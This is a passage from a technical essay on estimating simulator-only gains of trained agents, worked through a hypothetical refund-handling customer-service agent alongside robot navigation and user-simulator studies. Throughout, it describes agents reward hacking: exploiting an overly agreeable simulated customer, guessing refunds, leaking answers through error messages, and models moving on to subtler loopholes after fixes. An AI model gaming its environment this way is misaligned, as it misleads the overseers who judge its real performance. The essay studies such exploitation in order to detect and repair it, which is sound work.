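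Memory probably matters more in some tasks than in others. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that look-ahead bias is modest when models forecast returns from news. It also warns that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its developer states, which makes it harder to compare results from before and after that date. Hiding names removes obvious cues, but *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) notes that the information remains in the model's parameters.

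#### Leaks through the data feed

A badly built backtest can leak future news even to a trader with no memory. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded at closing prices, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it released each headline at its actual publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came mostly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed.

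To find such leaks, Wang copies the market data, replaces everything after a chosen moment with random values, and replays the agent's recorded decisions. If any of the agent's inputs from before that moment change, future information is leaking into them. The check found all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen moments fell on days when the agent made decisions. When the moments were at fixed points in the period, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

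The company can use the same method on its own simulator. It changes the correct refund amount in the hidden part of a task, replays the agent's recorded actions, and compares what the agent sees before looking up the order with the original record. The two should be identical. If an error message or a customer's remark differs, the simulator is leaking the answer. The company should check every turn at which the agent acts, because a leak may last for only one turn.

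Models can also memorize the simulator itself during training. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models traded in a simulated market based on a known economics experiment. Gemini 3 Flash used details of the design that its instructions had left out, including that prices depended on all the traders' expectations, to earn more at the expense of five weaker models. A customer-service agent could likewise have been trained on a public benchmark's tasks and answers. New seeds would not reveal this, and new tasks from the same public generator might not either. Tasks that the company writes itself, from orders placed after the model's training ended, are a much safer test.

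## Comparing simulated and real results on the same tasks

Even a task built from last week's orders uses a simulated customer when it runs in the simulator. So to measure the simulator-only gain, the company has to run both policies on matched tasks in the simulator and in deployment. This paired trial is the only check described here that estimates D directly.

Suppose each policy handles 400 real tasks. The trained agent completes 70% of them and the reference policy 58%, so the real gain is 12 points. In the simulator, with 1,000 tasks per policy, the gain was 24 points. Therefore

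D = (84 − 60) − (70 − 58) = 12 points

Each success rate p, measured on n tasks, has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the four samples are independent, the variance of D is the sum:

0.84 × 0.16/1000 + 0.60 × 0.40/1000 + 0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.58 × 0.42/400 = 0.00151

The square root is 0.039, or 3.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±7.6 points, so the 95% interval for D runs from roughly 4 to 20 points. The company can be fairly sure that some of the gain exists only in the simulator, but the share could be from a fifth to four-fifths. The removal test attributed 8 points to the agreeable customer, and this trial is too small to show whether the other 4 points have a separate cause.

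### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, ranks navigation robots in the same order as real-world trials. Later robotics studies build on this comparison. In each trial, a robot starts in an unfamiliar room, receives the coordinates of a goal, and has 200 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of it.

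They trained nine models by reinforcement learning, for 500 million steps each. The models differed in their visual input (a depth camera, a colour camera, or depth estimated from colour) and in the settings of the training simulator. The team then arranged cardboard boxes in a real room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every model made the same five trips in each layout, three times in the room and three times in its simulated copy, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours, compared with under a minute for the simulated ones.

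With the physics settings of a 2019 navigation contest that ran entirely in Habitat, nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation. In the real room their success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues summarised the match with Pearson's correlation. If policy i scores xᵢ in the simulator and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

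The correlation coefficient equals 1 when the models' simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. For success rates it was 0.18. It was higher, at 0.603, for a path-efficiency score that gives a successful run more credit the shorter its path and a failed run none, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

One cause was Habitat's handling of collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot's bumpers stop it on contact. Many game engines allow this sliding because it makes control smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot could slide around a corner and get credit for a path through the wall that was shorter than any real path.

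The team then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The version that best matched the real results had no sliding and no noise. With those settings, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for path efficiency, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models it then reported results for. With only nine models, the correlations are also very uncertain. The usual 95% interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. A fairer test would apply the chosen settings to models that weren't used to choose them.

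Kadian and colleagues don't calculate D, but their path-efficiency scores allow a rough estimate. The table averages them by how the models trained.

| Models | Real room | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

With the six models trained without sliding as the reference, D is 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08 in the original simulator and only about 0.01 with sliding turned off. This is what we would expect if the other three models had learned to exploit sliding. I would not rely on this result heavily, because more than half of the 0.08 comes from one reference model whose performance the simulator badly underestimated, and the two groups also trained with different amounts of noise.

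On average, the three models trained with sliding also did slightly better in the real room than the others. That fits poorly with the paper's statement that policies which rely on sliding fail disastrously in reality. These models may have learned to slide where it helped and still navigated well elsewhere.

### Matching the tasks

A simulated task matches a real one if both have the same starting state, goal, available actions and scoring rule. Small mismatches can matter. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles that made up their scanned rooms, the correlation between simulated and real results dropped by 23%. To score the real runs accurately, the team added a laser scanner, because the robot's wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 centimetres, twice the maximum distance from the goal that counted as success. The scanner cut the error to 7 centimetres.

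The wording of instructions can affect results as much as geometry does. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) compared two robot models at picking up objects in *MolmoSpaces*, a large collection of simulated homes and other interiors. The newer model led by 14 points with some phrasings of the instruction, but by no more than 1 point with phrasings common in the training data. If the instructions in a paired trial are worded differently in simulation and reality, the wording alone could therefore produce a large D.

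The company can match real tasks to simulated ones in two ways. It can assign incoming requests to the two policies at random, then build a simulated copy of each request from the account and order as they stood when the customer wrote. Without random assignment, if the reference policy ran in November and the trained agent in December, the comparison would also include the effect of the Christmas rush. The company can also pay people to play the customers in its existing simulated tasks. Real customers provide better evidence because role-players have no money at stake, but only a role-played task can be given to both policies.

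With role-players, both policies can attempt the same 400 tasks, which makes the estimate more precise. Suppose both policies complete 48% of the tasks, the trained agent alone completes another 22%, and the reference policy alone completes another 10%. The success rates are still 70% and 58%, but the standard error of the real gain falls from 3.4 points to 2.8, and the interval for D narrows from ±7.6 to ±6.6.

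The estimate of 12 points for D also assumes that the simulated and real test sets have the same mix of tasks. The trained agent's simulated gain was 8 points on order enquiries, 14 on exchanges and 55 on refunds. If the real tasks were 60% enquiries, 25% exchanges and 15% refunds, the simulated gain for that mix would be 16.6 points instead of 24. D would then be 4.6 points, and the other 7.4 would reflect the company's choice of test tasks.

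### Policies trained to different degrees

A single value of D doesn't show when the exploitation began. For that, the company can include earlier checkpoints from the same training run:

| Policy | Simulator | Real customers | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 58% | 0 |
| Early checkpoint | 70% | 67% | 1 |
| Middle checkpoint | 78% | 71% | 5 |
| Final agent | 84% | 70% | 12 |

The gains from early training carried over almost completely to real customers, but the last 6 points of simulated improvement came with no improvement in the real success rate. If the simulator were just easier than real customers, the gap between the two columns would probably stay about the same, but it grows from 2 points to 14. The difference between 71% and 70% is too small to be meaningful by itself, since each real rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

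The nine navigation models all trained for the same number of steps, so they can't show this pattern. Policies that differ only in their cameras or architecture may all have exploited the simulator equally, or not at all. If the company can run only 800 real tasks, it should use them on the reference policy and the final agent, because that comparison gives the most precise estimate of the D it cares about.

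### Limiting harm in a pilot

The most heavily trained policy is the most likely to have learned something harmful, so the company shouldn't start by giving it 400 customers. It can begin with role-players, then let the agent handle real requests while staff approve each refund. It can also cap refund amounts and let customers ask for a person at any time. Kadian and colleagues took similar precautions by having a person watch the robot and ending a run after 40 collisions.

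These safeguards can distort the result. If staff correct a wrong refund without recording it, the agent gets credit for a task it would have failed. The company should record what the agent proposed and count the task as a failure whenever staff had to step in. If the pilot leaves out refunds above $100, its D applies only to smaller refunds, where guessing may do less damage.

A short pilot without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If the agent makes no serious errors in 50 conversations, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. After 400 conversations without one, the upper limit is about 0.75%. The company should decide before the pilot what would make it stop for safety reasons. It shouldn't stop early just because the gain looks good, since checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real gain.

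### How many real tasks

With the same success rates and 1,000 simulated tasks per policy, the precision of D depends on the number of real tasks as follows:

| Real tasks per policy | 95% interval for D, in points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±19.0 |
| 100 | ±13.7 |
| 200 | ±10.1 |
| 400 | ±7.6 |
| 1,600 | ±5.0 |

A pilot with 50 tasks per policy can reveal bugs and obvious harm, but it would usually miss a D of 12. If D is 12, the company needs about 310 real tasks per policy for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. If D is 6, it needs roughly 5,000.

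Extra simulated tasks help only when the real sample is already large. With 400 real tasks, increasing the simulated tasks from 1,000 to 100,000 narrows the interval only from ±7.6 to ±6.6. For the smaller D of 6, though, running 10,000 simulated tasks per policy would cut the real tasks needed from roughly 5,000 to 1,000, which is worthwhile wherever simulation takes few resources.

### What a high correlation can hide

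Many studies report how well a simulator ranks policies instead of estimating D. Besides Pearson's correlation, they commonly use two measures. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula, so it equals 1 whenever the simulator gets the order exactly right. Mean maximum rank violation, where lower is better, measures how far apart the real scores of misordered policies are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in score between that policy and any other that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none, and then averages these values over all policies.

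All three can look excellent when one policy has exploited the simulator. Suppose the company also tests three weaker agents, and consider two possible results for the trained one:

| Policy | Simulator | Real, case A | Real, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Weak agent 2 | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Weak agent 3 | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Reference | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Trained agent | 84% | 70% | 55% |
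| Pearson's correlation | | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 0.012 |
| D for the trained agent | | 12 | 27 |

In case A the simulator ranks all five agents correctly, although only half of the trained agent's gain carries over to reality. In case B training made the agent worse than the reference policy, yet the correlation is still higher than the 0.844 that Kadian and colleagues reached after fixing their simulator. The correlation stays high because the weak agents spread the scores over a wide range, which the simulator reproduces correctly. Adding more weak agents would raise it further but give the company no information about the agent it wants to deploy.

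A correlation also applies only to the kind of policy that produced it. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) compared five pretrained vision networks that robot policies used to process camera images. For four tasks with robot arms and fingers, they trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation, and trained another set on real demonstrations and tested it on real robots. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.895. But when they ran the simulator-trained policies on the real robots, success on two tasks, reaching a position and picking up a bottle, fell from as much as 97% in simulation to 0% for every network.

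These policies learned by copying demonstrations rather than by pursuing a reward, so they probably failed because real images and physics were unfamiliar, not because they had learned an exploit. Still, their failure could not be predicted from the 0.895. In the same study, policies trained on a fifth task, navigation, by reinforcement learning in simulation kept much of their success in a real apartment. The best policy succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality, though on only ten real trips.

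### Recent comparisons with robots

Most recent work tests vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five of these models in three simulators and on a real robot arm, using nine tabletop tasks. It tested them with changes to the scene's appearance, the placement of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. The averages over these changes were:

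| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson's correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no changed objects) | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

An average can hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five models matched the real one perfectly when the instructions changed, but the rank correlation was zero when the scene looked different. The real data are also limited, with only five runs per model, task and type of change. Over nine tasks that makes 45 runs, which leaves a standard error of up to 7 points, so chance could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

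The paper also checks whether models fail for the same reasons in each simulator as they do in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changed placement. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena changed placement reduced performance most by far. The company could make the same comparison between its simulator and its real customers. If disputes hurt the agent most in deployment but forgotten order numbers hurt it most in the simulator, similar overall success rates would be partly a coincidence.

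A little fine-tuning on demonstrations from REALM raised the rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.700 to 0.875, probably because the models had adapted to the simulator's images. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* suggests that the models had overfitted to the simulated tasks and so responded less to changes such as reworded instructions. A simulator may therefore be a poor predictor for heavily trained models even if it predicts well for lightly adapted ones.

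Kim and colleagues report the highest correlations, 0.96 (Pearson) and 0.98 (rank) for picking up objects. However, the real scores came from other groups' tests rather than a paired trial, including 752 picking episodes from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot evaluation. The simulated and real scenes didn't match, and the RoboArena scores gave partial credit. The main models had also learned mostly from real-world data. The result is good evidence that the simulator can rank such models, but we can infer little from it about a policy trained for millions of steps to maximize reward in that simulator.

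#### Similar scores from different behaviour

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares one model's results on eight tasks in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for a progress score that gives credit for completed stages. Without the three tasks that need precise movements, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.99. Because these figures come from one model, they show how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for that model, but not whether it would correctly identify the better of two models.

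In one task, the robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but it behaved differently in the two settings. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one needed about ten, and something similar happened in nearly every episode. The simulator made grasping too hard but made failed grasps harmless, and these errors largely cancelled out in the success rate.

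The differences between simulation and reality didn't cancel out when a failed attempt affected later ones. The model placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real runs and in none of the simulated ones. A clumsy attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the model couldn't continue from there.

The model had never trained on simulated data, so it hadn't learned to exploit the free retries. A policy trained in this simulator might well learn to grab carelessly until something worked. In a paired trial, the company should therefore compare behaviour as well as success: how many calls the agent makes, how often it repeats them, how many turns a conversation takes and how often the agent looks up the order before proposing a refund. A difference in any of these can reveal a simulator error that doesn't change the success rate.

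### Simulated customers and real people

For language-model agents, the most thorough comparison is the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, in which 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks. Their User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100, is the average of six scores. Four compare how the people and the models behaved as customers: their communication style, how they gave information, how they asked for clarification, and how they reacted to errors. The fifth compares their ratings of the agent, and the sixth compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty.

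Each behaviour score averages the scores of several measurements. A measurement scores 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulated customers' figure and H is the human customers' figure. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a polite phrase, against 15.3% of human turns, which gives a score of about 48.

The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. Zhou and colleagues got 92.7 when they compared groups of people with each other in the same way. The agent's success rate was up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people, and one shop task helps to explain why. A person who wanted to return an air purifier gave information in small pieces over eight turns, whereas GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, wrote full, helpful sentences and finished in three.

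As with the robot and the spoon, a simulator can come close to the real success rate and still behave differently. Among the leading customer simulators, GPT-4o matched success rates best. Its average error across difficulty levels was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. But it scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style. An auditor who looked only at success rates would have rated it among the most realistic simulated customers.

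Asking the simulator to act more human did not fix this. On 50 tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

The study measured a 14-point performance gap for one agent, GPT-5.2, rather than simulator-only gain. GPT-5.2 had not trained against any of the 31 simulated customers, and an untrained or weaker agent might have shown the same gap. The team also ran Gemini-3.1-Pro with five of the simulated customers and found much the same ranking of simulators, but people tested only GPT-5.2. The participants were people in the United States playing a role, and most were native English speakers.

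Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Case A shows that this isn't enough for an agent trained in the simulator. For such an agent, the human test should include the reference policy so that developers can calculate D.

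Few studies train an agent on simulated users and then test it on people, and their results differ. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training raised the assistant's simulated reward, but people preferred it to the untrained version only about half the time. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe a better result from UserRL, a system that trained a mid-sized open model with simulated users on tasks such as persuasion and travel planning. The model outperformed proprietary ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result. This shows that the trained model is useful to people, but measuring how much of the simulated gain was real would require comparing the model with its own untrained version.

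The τ-bench protocol, which has three human conversations for each of 165 tasks, or 495 in total, could supply that comparison. Researchers could train an agent against one of the simulated customers, then run the trained and untrained versions through 495 human conversations and 1,000 simulated ones each. Assuming success rates like the company's, they could then estimate D to within about 7 points.

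## Acting on a finding without spoiling the tests

In the paired trial, the simulator-only gain was an estimated 12 points, half the gain in the simulator. The company can repair the simulator and retrain, penalize the agent for the exploit, restrict where it acts, or return to the reference policy. It will want to rerun its checks afterwards, but a check becomes less informative once its results guide training.

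### Repair, charge, restrict or discard

Repairing the simulator removes the cause, and it doesn't have to make legitimate solutions harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared ordinary test environments for tool-using agents with hardened ones, which gave the agents less access to files and to the scoring. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% in the hardened environments, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

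Repairs have to continue during training, because a learning policy finds flaws that inspection missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, even though they had audited the environments beforehand.

Fixing one flaw often exposes another. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that frontier models could exploit 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks (16%) without seeing the scoring code. When the paper's fixer blocked an exploit, the attacking model switched to exploits that had not appeared before. Likewise, once the company's simulated customer refuses wrong amounts, the agent may start using an error message that reveals the right amount.

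A repair can also introduce new errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) supplies each fix as a test and verifies the test by running it. The company could similarly keep, as tests, a wrong refund proposal that the repaired simulated customer must refuse and a correct one that it must accept. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* trains the simulated user to behave more like real users. The company should judge such a repair by the policies it produces, since Singh found that fine-tuning can make a simulator more accurate but the policies trained in it worse. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, warns that matching one simulator closely to the hardware can lock a team into that simulator, because the results may not transfer to another simulator.

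Retraining may not help even if the repair is good. Bao and colleagues also trained agents with the simulated customer whose sentences sometimes went missing. On τ²-bench, the scores of their 4-billion-parameter agents then dropped less when sentences were missing, but only because the agents scored lower with the customer who spoke clearly. They scored no better with the unclear one.

Penalizing the exploit means subtracting reward when, for example, the agent proposes a refund without looking up the order. This is quick, but the agent can learn to look up the order and ignore what it finds. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to score well under simulated regulations, including 32 with loopholes that real institutions later closed. Each time the model exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it, and plans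 that broke the rule earned no reward. The model moved on to subtler loopholes and rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. Larger penalties slowed the search but didn't stop it. The reward included a bonus for beating the best score so far, so a model in an ordinary training run may search less persistently.

The company could restrict the agent without retraining it by switching to the reference policy whenever its past chats don't cover a conversation. This would leave a gain of 11.2 points by the simulator's scores. The company would have to check each of the agent's proposals before the customer sees it, because an odd proposal is often what takes the conversation outside the data. The restriction would also block useful new behaviour, and it wouldn't stop the agent from guessing in ordinary refund conversations.

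Discarding the agent makes sense if the reference policy does as well with real customers, or if the agent's mistakes are too harmful. Here, discarding it would give up a real gain of 12 points and leave the flaw in the simulator for the next agent to find.

### Training a simulator against its exploiters

These repairs all start with a flaw that someone has already found. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* combines the search and the repair in a game between two players. A model player chooses the simulator M̂, and a policy player chooses a policy π. If V(π, M) is the policy's expected total reward in the real setting M, with later rewards counting less, the objective is

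min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

The policy player looks for the policy whose real and simulated rewards differ most, and the model player changes the simulator to shrink that difference. If the largest difference is 3 points, D cannot exceed 6 points for any pair of policies.

Trying every policy in the real setting is impossible, so the paper trains a critic, a network that learns to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. The critic estimates the simulator's error at each step. The policy player then uses ordinary reinforcement learning in the real setting, with that error as its reward, and the model player retrains on the data this produces. The paper proves that

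largest difference ≤ γ × L × E

Here E is the largest total error that any policy can accumulate, γ is the discount on later rewards, and L measures how sharply the simulated value can change between similar states. A small E therefore guarantees that the simulator is roughly right about every policy, but E can also be large when the simulator is roughly right, because some errors have no effect on reward.

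Another guarantee depends on how well the training data cover what policies might do. Suppose refund proposals made without a lookup are 10% of the trained agent's actions but only 0.1% of the data. The bound is then at least 100 times looser than it would be if the data matched the agent's behaviour. If the data contain no such proposals, there is no guarantee.

A simulator fitted only for prediction accuracy has to model whatever is common or noisy in the data, such as the static on a background television in the paper's example. The static doesn't matter in the game because it affects no policy's reward. The paper also constructs a repeated prediction problem in which the excess error of accuracy fitting shrinks with the number of rounds T as T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/2) for a method that minimises the relevant error directly. Cutting the excess error tenfold therefore takes 10,000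 times as many rounds with accuracy fitting and 100 times as many with the direct method. This disadvantage disappears when the task is to estimate one fixed distribution.

On five control tasks, the game-based method reduced prediction error in sensitive regions, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On one task, a pendulum, it also reduced average accuracy. In a second experiment, new policies trained entirely inside simulators learned with the game-based method came close to the best possible real reward on all four tasks, while those trained in simulators fitted for accuracy failed on three.

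The experiments don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the data differed too. In the first, the simulator fitted for accuracy was trained only on the biased starting data. In the second, even the game-based method fitted its final simulator for accuracy, using data the policy player had collected. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from collecting data where the simulator is wrong. The "real" setting was also a physics engine, and each method used a million steps in it. The company can't run an error-seeking agent on its customers, but it could have staff role-play replies to the agent's strangest proposals and add those replies to its data.

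### Why a check wears out

Suppose 100 candidate agents are equally good with real customers. Forty exploit nothing, forty exploit the agreeable customer, and twenty exploit the error message that reveals refund amounts. Either exploit adds 8 points to the simulated score. A check that detects only the first exploit rejects forty agents, which raises the share using the error message from a fifth to a third. If the company then keeps the highest scorer, it will almost certainly choose an agent that uses the error message. Penalising detected exploits during training has a similar effect, because the policy keeps any exploit that the check misses.

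A check that no longer finds anything may therefore only have reached the limit of what it can detect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to attack its training environments, fixed what the agent found, and repeated this until the agent could find no successful exploit. This is a sensible way to repair an environment, but the final clean result is not independent evidence, because the repairs continued until it appeared. Testing the repaired environments would require a different attacker. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, the second simulated user revealed the agent's decline because that user was not part of training.

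### Keeping a test useful

The simplest protection is a sealed final test. Someone outside the training team holds it, the team commits to one agent, and that agent takes the test once, so the result can't have influenced any earlier choice. If the agent fails and the team retrains it, the retrained agent needs a new sealed test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to automated search. It freezes the shortlist when the search ends and keeps the tasks used to choose a winner separate from those used to score it.

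#### A budget of looks

When new tests are expensive, the team can reuse one and limit what it learns each time. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, do this for a program that repeatedly modifies itself. The test reports only whether to adopt a change. Later changes can then depend on the test tasks only through past yes-or-no answers, so the method can count every possible sequence of answers and divide its permitted error among them. With one candidate per round and p adoptions before round t, the next comparison gets

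δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

where α is the permitted chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p adoptions in the earlier rounds. If α is 5%, the fifth round after two adoptions gets about 0.0023%. Suppose half of that goes to the adoption decision, and the old and new agents get different results on 40 tasks. The new agent must win at least 34 of them, whereas 26 would be enough in a single test at the 5% level.

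In 30 runs on a classification task, always adopting the change that scored best on 2,000 reused examples led to 75 changes that didn't help. The budgeted method adopted no unhelpful changes, and its final improvement was almost the same (7.02 points against 7.04). In this experiment, the budget mainly helped to show which changes worked.

Repeated use makes a test unreliable sooner when the feedback is detailed. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks using only leaderboard feedback. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the attacker ranked first on the test but not on held-out data in 49% of trials on average. When it showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, the figure was 95%. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah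 and Duchi also cite a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. Still, the company should use one set of tasks for detailed diagnosis and another for a plain pass or fail.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced a method that returns scores as well as decisions. Developers can study the training tasks freely, but they can query the holdout tasks only through this procedure:

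1. Compare the candidate's average score on the training tasks with its average on the holdout tasks.
2. If the difference is below a threshold plus random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus random noise, and reduce a budget B by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, a candidate that scores 86% in training and 84% on the holdout would usually get back its training score, 86%. One that scores 91% and 84% would get an answer near 84%, which would use one unit of the budget. Because of the noise, changing any single holdout task would barely affect the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. Developers can therefore use the answers however they like and still be unlikely to overfit the holdout.

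The guarantee for m candidates is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the candidate's true average, until B candidates have had training averages more than τ/2 from their true averages. The required number of holdout tasks grows only with the logarithm of m, but the constants are very large. For a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 55 million tasks for 100 candidates and about 84 million for 10,000. Dwork and colleagues note that the proof's settings are not intended for direct use.

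An experiment with looser settings used 10,000 holdout examples and randomly assigned labels, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst used the holdout to help choose 500 features and then again to test the resulting classifier. The measured accuracy was more than 63% with an ordinary holdout, but stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy with the noisy threshold.

These methods, like the corrections for luck, can't detect a flaw that affects every simulated task. The company's sealed test should therefore use the second simulator or, better, real customers.

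### The company's results together

The costs in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Check | Cost | What it flagged | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh simulated tasks | 2,000 simulated conversations | The chosen checkpoint's 88.5% fell to 84%, about what luck would explain | Flaws that affect every task |
| Removing the agreeable customer | Two days' work | 8 of the 24 points | Flaws nobody listed |
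| Adding failed calls at the logged rate of 1% | A week's work | 11 points if any failure ends the task, about 2 if both policies recover from 81% of failures | Guessing, which needs few calls |
| Data support | A week's work | 12.8 points came from unsupported tasks | Whether those successes were real |
| Second simulator | Two months' work by another team | 10 points disappeared | Flaws both simulators share |
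| Paired trial | 800 supervised real conversations | 12 points exist only in the simulator | Which flaw caused them, and rare harms |

The 8, 11, 12.8 and 10 points add up to about 42, more than the entire gain of 24, because several checks can flag the same success. Suppose the agent offers an absurd amount of store credit and the simulated customer accepts. Removing the agreeable customer eliminates that success, the data-support check marks it as unsupported, and the second simulator rejects it too.

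The company has to make the changes together to measure their combined effect. If call failures are independent of how the customer behaves, removing the agreeable customer and adding the worst-case failures leaves a gain of 7 points, whereas subtracting the two separate effects from 24 would give about 5. If both policies recover from 81% of failures, the gain with both changes is about 14 points. The paired trial measures all the flaws at once, so its 12 points replace these estimates and shouldn't be added to them.

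### A reasoned decision

The trained agent beat the reference policy by 12 points with real customers (95% interval about 5 to 19), which is a good reason not to discard it. But the middle checkpoint did about as well with real customers and had a much smaller simulator-only gain. The company should deploy the middle checkpoint and require staff approval whenever it proposes a refund without looking up the order.

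Meanwhile, the company should repair the simulated customer and retrain from the early checkpoint, because the final agent has already learned to guess. It should keep the second simulator out of training, commit to one new agent, and run another paired trial with new customers, comparing the new agent with both the deployed checkpoint and the old reference policy. If the new agent is no better, the company has lost some training time but still has a good agent in use.

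Suppose the company couldn't run a real trial before launch. The second simulator and the combined test both suggest a gain of about 14 points, but both use simulated customers who may be politer than real people. The original simulator also ranks the final agent 6 points above the middle checkpoint, and the company wouldn't know that the middle checkpoint does just as well. It should start with order enquiries, where mistakes are easy to correct, and leave refunds to staff. It should also keep the reference policy running on a random share of enquiries, so that the launch provides the comparison a trial would have. If the launch couldn't be limited or reversed, the company should keep the reference policy.

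### The audit record

Singh provides a good model for record-keeping. Every claim in his ledger has a permanent number, and a claim that turns out to be wrong stays there with a pointer to its replacement. For the first part of the project, he replaced 24 of 310 entries. He also withdrew his claim that one rule had been fixed in advance, because he had committed the rule to the project's version history 2.9 hours after the runs finished. In another case, 3,200 overlapping stretches of robot motion contained only four independent ones, so a record should give the number of independent tests as well as the number of scores.

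An auditor should demand at least the following:

| Entry | What it must state | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw list | Every known flaw, when someone listed it, and whether anyone tested it | Five flaws listed before anyone read transcripts; two tested |
| Number of trials | All candidates scored, features removed and looks at each test | 100 checkpoints; one feature removed; one look at the second simulator |
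| Frictions used | Type, size, source and each policy's recovery rate | 1% failed calls, from staff software logs; recovery not yet measured |
| Data support | The measure, the cut-off, and the gain on each side of it | Distance to past chats; 16.0 points on 700 supported tasks, 42.7 on 300 unsupported |
| Held-out results | What changed, and both policies' scores | New tasks: 84% and 60%; second simulator: 75% and 61% |
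| Paired results | How tasks matched, both policies' scores in both settings, and the interval for D | 400 real tasks per policy: 70% and 58%; D of 12, from 4 to 20 |

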